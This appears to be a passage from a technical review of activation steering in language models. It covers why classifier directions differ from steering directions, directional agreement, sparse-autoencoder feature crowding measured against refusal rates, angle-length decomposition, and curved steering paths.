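The angle did not predict behaviour either. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity, even though its two directions were also nearly perpendicular. In a test of 20 questions on Gemma 2-2B, steering along the detection direction built from words raised refusals from 60% to 85%. Steering along the part of the control direction perpendicular to that detection direction raised them to 80%, a difference of one reply. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine describes the gap between detection and control but does not predict how steerable a behaviour is.

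Another reason for the gap is that the best classifier is usually a different direction from the difference in means. If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier points along

Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

which favours dimensions with little variation. Suppose two classes differ by 3 units on one axis, where the standard deviation is 3, and by 0.3 units on another, where it is 0.1. The classifier relies almost entirely on the second axis, and its cosine with the difference in means is only 0.11. If the model's behaviour depends on the first axis, steering along the classifier's direction will do almost nothing.

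Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found such a gap in three instruction-tuned models from different families. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, and the best direction for steering differed from the best direction for classification in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering direction was consistently closer to the difference in means. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for classification and steering.

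Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer with a classifier's weights changed the activations there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and behaviour stayed the same. With steering over a range of layers, the change reached the output.

These failures suggest testing whether a concept can be decoded with the model's own output stage, rather than with a newly trained classifier. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) does this by passing intermediate activations through the model's final mapping from activations to words. Across 24 concept families, concepts that were easier to decode this way were also easier to steer. The study measured this relationship in four architectures. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer chosen using this measure worked better than steering at the middle layer for all five families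 tested.

However, readability and steering effects both increase with depth, which could explain some of their correlation. Like Ong and colleagues' propagation forecast, readability also depends on how the model processes a direction, not just on the direction's geometry.

### Agreement among the examples

Separability is more informative when researchers compare different behaviours at the same layer. Braun compared 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, in the same study as the sample-size test described earlier. For each behaviour, Braun divided the distance between the two class means along the steering vector by the spread within the classes. Behaviours with higher values had larger steering effects.

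This measure depends on which direction is used. Braun also trained classifiers on 500 positive and 500 negative examples of each behaviour. In the cases shown, the classifiers separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even for a behaviour that steered poorly. This is expected because a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. Separation along the steering vector is a harder test because the vector was not chosen to maximise separation.

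Braun's other predictor is directional agreement. Each training example consists of one question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Subtracting the activations for the two answers gives a difference vector, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and s. If all the differences have the same length L, it equals

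‖s‖ / L

because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel and leave a short average. In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones. This corresponds to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

A steering vector can be measured precisely even when agreement is low. When the differences are four times as long as their average, the formula from the section on stability gives an expected cosine of about 0.94 between vectors from two separate samples of 250 pairs. The vector can still steer poorly, because it is an average of examples that need different changes.

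Directional agreement had statistically significant rank correlations with the average steering effect, a summary steerability score and the share of anti-steerable cases, in which steering makes the desired answer less likely. About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering can therefore fail on many questions even when its average effect is positive.

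Some of these failures may come from the answer format. Suppose a vector raises the desired answer's score by 1 relative to the other answer's, but also raises B's score by 3 relative to A's. The desired answer then gains 4 points when it is B and loses 2 when it is A. If each letter is the desired answer half the time, the average gain is 1, but half the questions are anti-steerable. Braun cites earlier work that attributes much of the variation to such letter preferences, and argues that they are one example of a wider disagreement among the differences.

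A fixed vector can have different effects on different inputs because the gradient of the behaviour changes from one input to the next. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) examines this using the derivatives of the model's output and concludes that a structure's causal influence depends on context. A single number for a direction therefore cannot predict its effect on every input.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, acknowledges that they cover only one model and multiple-choice questions. The steering tests used new questions, but directional agreement has not yet predicted which behaviours can be steered in a new model. Refusal in free-form replies, which have no pair of answer letters to compare, would be a harder test.

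### Crowded features are often easier to steer

Sparse autoencoders provide thousands of candidate directions, so a way to choose among them would save a lot of work. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature's neighbours predict how hard it is to steer. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a feature's vector and those of its 50 nearest neighbours, which doesn't require running the language model. To measure difficulty, they increased the steering strength in steps until refusals on 100 safety-related prompts rose by 10 percentage points.

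In Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, with a dictionary of 65,536 features, features in more crowded regions tended to need weaker steering. The rank correlation between crowding and required steering strength was −0.44 over 89 features. The table shows the correlation in each setting, excluding features that never reached the threshold.

| Model | Layer | Features in dictionary | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
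| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 16,384 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 65,536 | −0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 16,384 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 16,384 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 16,384 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 16,384 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 131,072 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 131,072 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 32,768 | about 0 |

This predictor gave mixed results when tested on new models. It worked in both sizes of Gemma, only weakly in Llama, and not at all among the responsive features in Qwen. When Khan and colleagues included the Qwen features that never reached the threshold, the correlation became positive (0.28), meaning that crowded features tended to be harder to steer. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen were trained with a different method from those for Gemma, so the differences in results may not come from the language models.

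Even in Gemma, crowding can only help rank features. Regression models that used crowding and two related measures explained at most 7% of the variance in required strength on features left out of the fit. At layer 20 with the larger dictionary, crowding still did better than a quick behavioural test. That test measured the change in refusal at a steering strength of 1, which had a correlation of only −0.34 with the required strength.

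Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering along one feature also pushes the activation along its neighbours, which helps only if the neighbours promote refusal too. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 with the average direction of the refusal-related features, compared with 0.04 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

Crowding may therefore be partly a proxy for similarity to refusal. Comparing crowding with each feature's own cosine similarity to the refusal direction would show whether the neighbours add any information. The experiment also tested only increases in refusal. Its phrase-matching classifier missed about 42% of the refusals that an independent judge identified, which makes the required steering strengths look higher than they are.

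### Angle and length

Adding a steering vector changes both the angle of an activation and its length, so the steering coefficient α affects both at once. Suppose an activation of length 10 is perpendicular to the steering direction. Adding 10 units along that direction raises the activation's cosine with it from 0 to 0.71 and its length to 14.1. The same addition to a perpendicular activation of length 40 raises the cosine to only 0.24 and the length to 41.2. The same coefficient can therefore steer some tokens much more strongly than others.

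Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two changes. If r is the original length of the activation, s the unit steering direction and v the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to s, they set the new activation to

y = βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here γ is the cosine that the new activation has with the steering direction, and β changes its length without changing its angle.

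They tested seven text models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. Classifiers worked about as well when every activation had the same length, and classifiers that saw only the length did little better than chance, so the models encoded these concepts mostly in the direction of their activations.

Length still affected fluency. With γ fixed at 0.7, making the activations 20% longer than the originals reduced perplexity (how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity each changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Restoring an activation's original length, as some steering methods do, can therefore make a model less fluent when the change of angle is large.

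The result covers several models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, but the researchers steered each at only one depth and did not test refusal. It may not extend further, because shrinking activations in the vision-encoder experiment changed refusals dramatically. The total shrinkage was probably much larger than 15%, since shrinking by 15% at each of four consecutive layers would leave some of the original signal at about half its size.

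The angle reached by steering is a more comparable measure of strength than α, but it does not show which direction to choose. Aparin and Gaintseva compared ways of applying a direction, but they found every direction by taking a difference in means.

### Curved paths in place of straight lines

All the measures so far rely on the assumption that steering in a straight line is the right kind of intervention. This may fail for concepts that models arrange along a curve. If the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about 22% of the radius from the centre, where activations do not correspond to any day. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

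In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along curved and straight paths in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve or a straight line, and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

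Curved paths moved probability smoothly through the intermediate answers, whereas straight paths often made it jump between distant ones. The researchers measured this by adding up how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without intervention. For days of the week, the total was 0.34 for curved paths and 0.93 for straight ones. For ages, it was 5.21 for curved paths and 13.49 for straight ones. Across the four tasks, the total for straight paths was about 2.8 times the total for curved paths.

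Some of this advantage is built into the comparison, because the curve passes through the average activation for Wednesday, where the model would be expected to say "Wednesday". In a more informative reverse test, the researchers started from a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to follow the fitted curve. The resulting paths matched the curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78 compared with 0.23 to 0.42.

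Curved surfaces also worked better than straight lines for positions on grids that Llama learned from its prompt, and in a small video model that predicts the movement of a car. However, Llama was the only language model tested, and the researchers had to fit a new curve or surface for each task.

Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal among the concepts for future work to examine. Refusal would be harder to study this way because there are no agreed intermediate states between answering and refusing, as there are between Monday and Thursday. Emotions may be a better starting point. Sun and colleagues found that 27 emotions formed a fairly clear ring in Llama-3.1-8B, so steering in a straight line from one emotion to another could pass through activations that represent neither.
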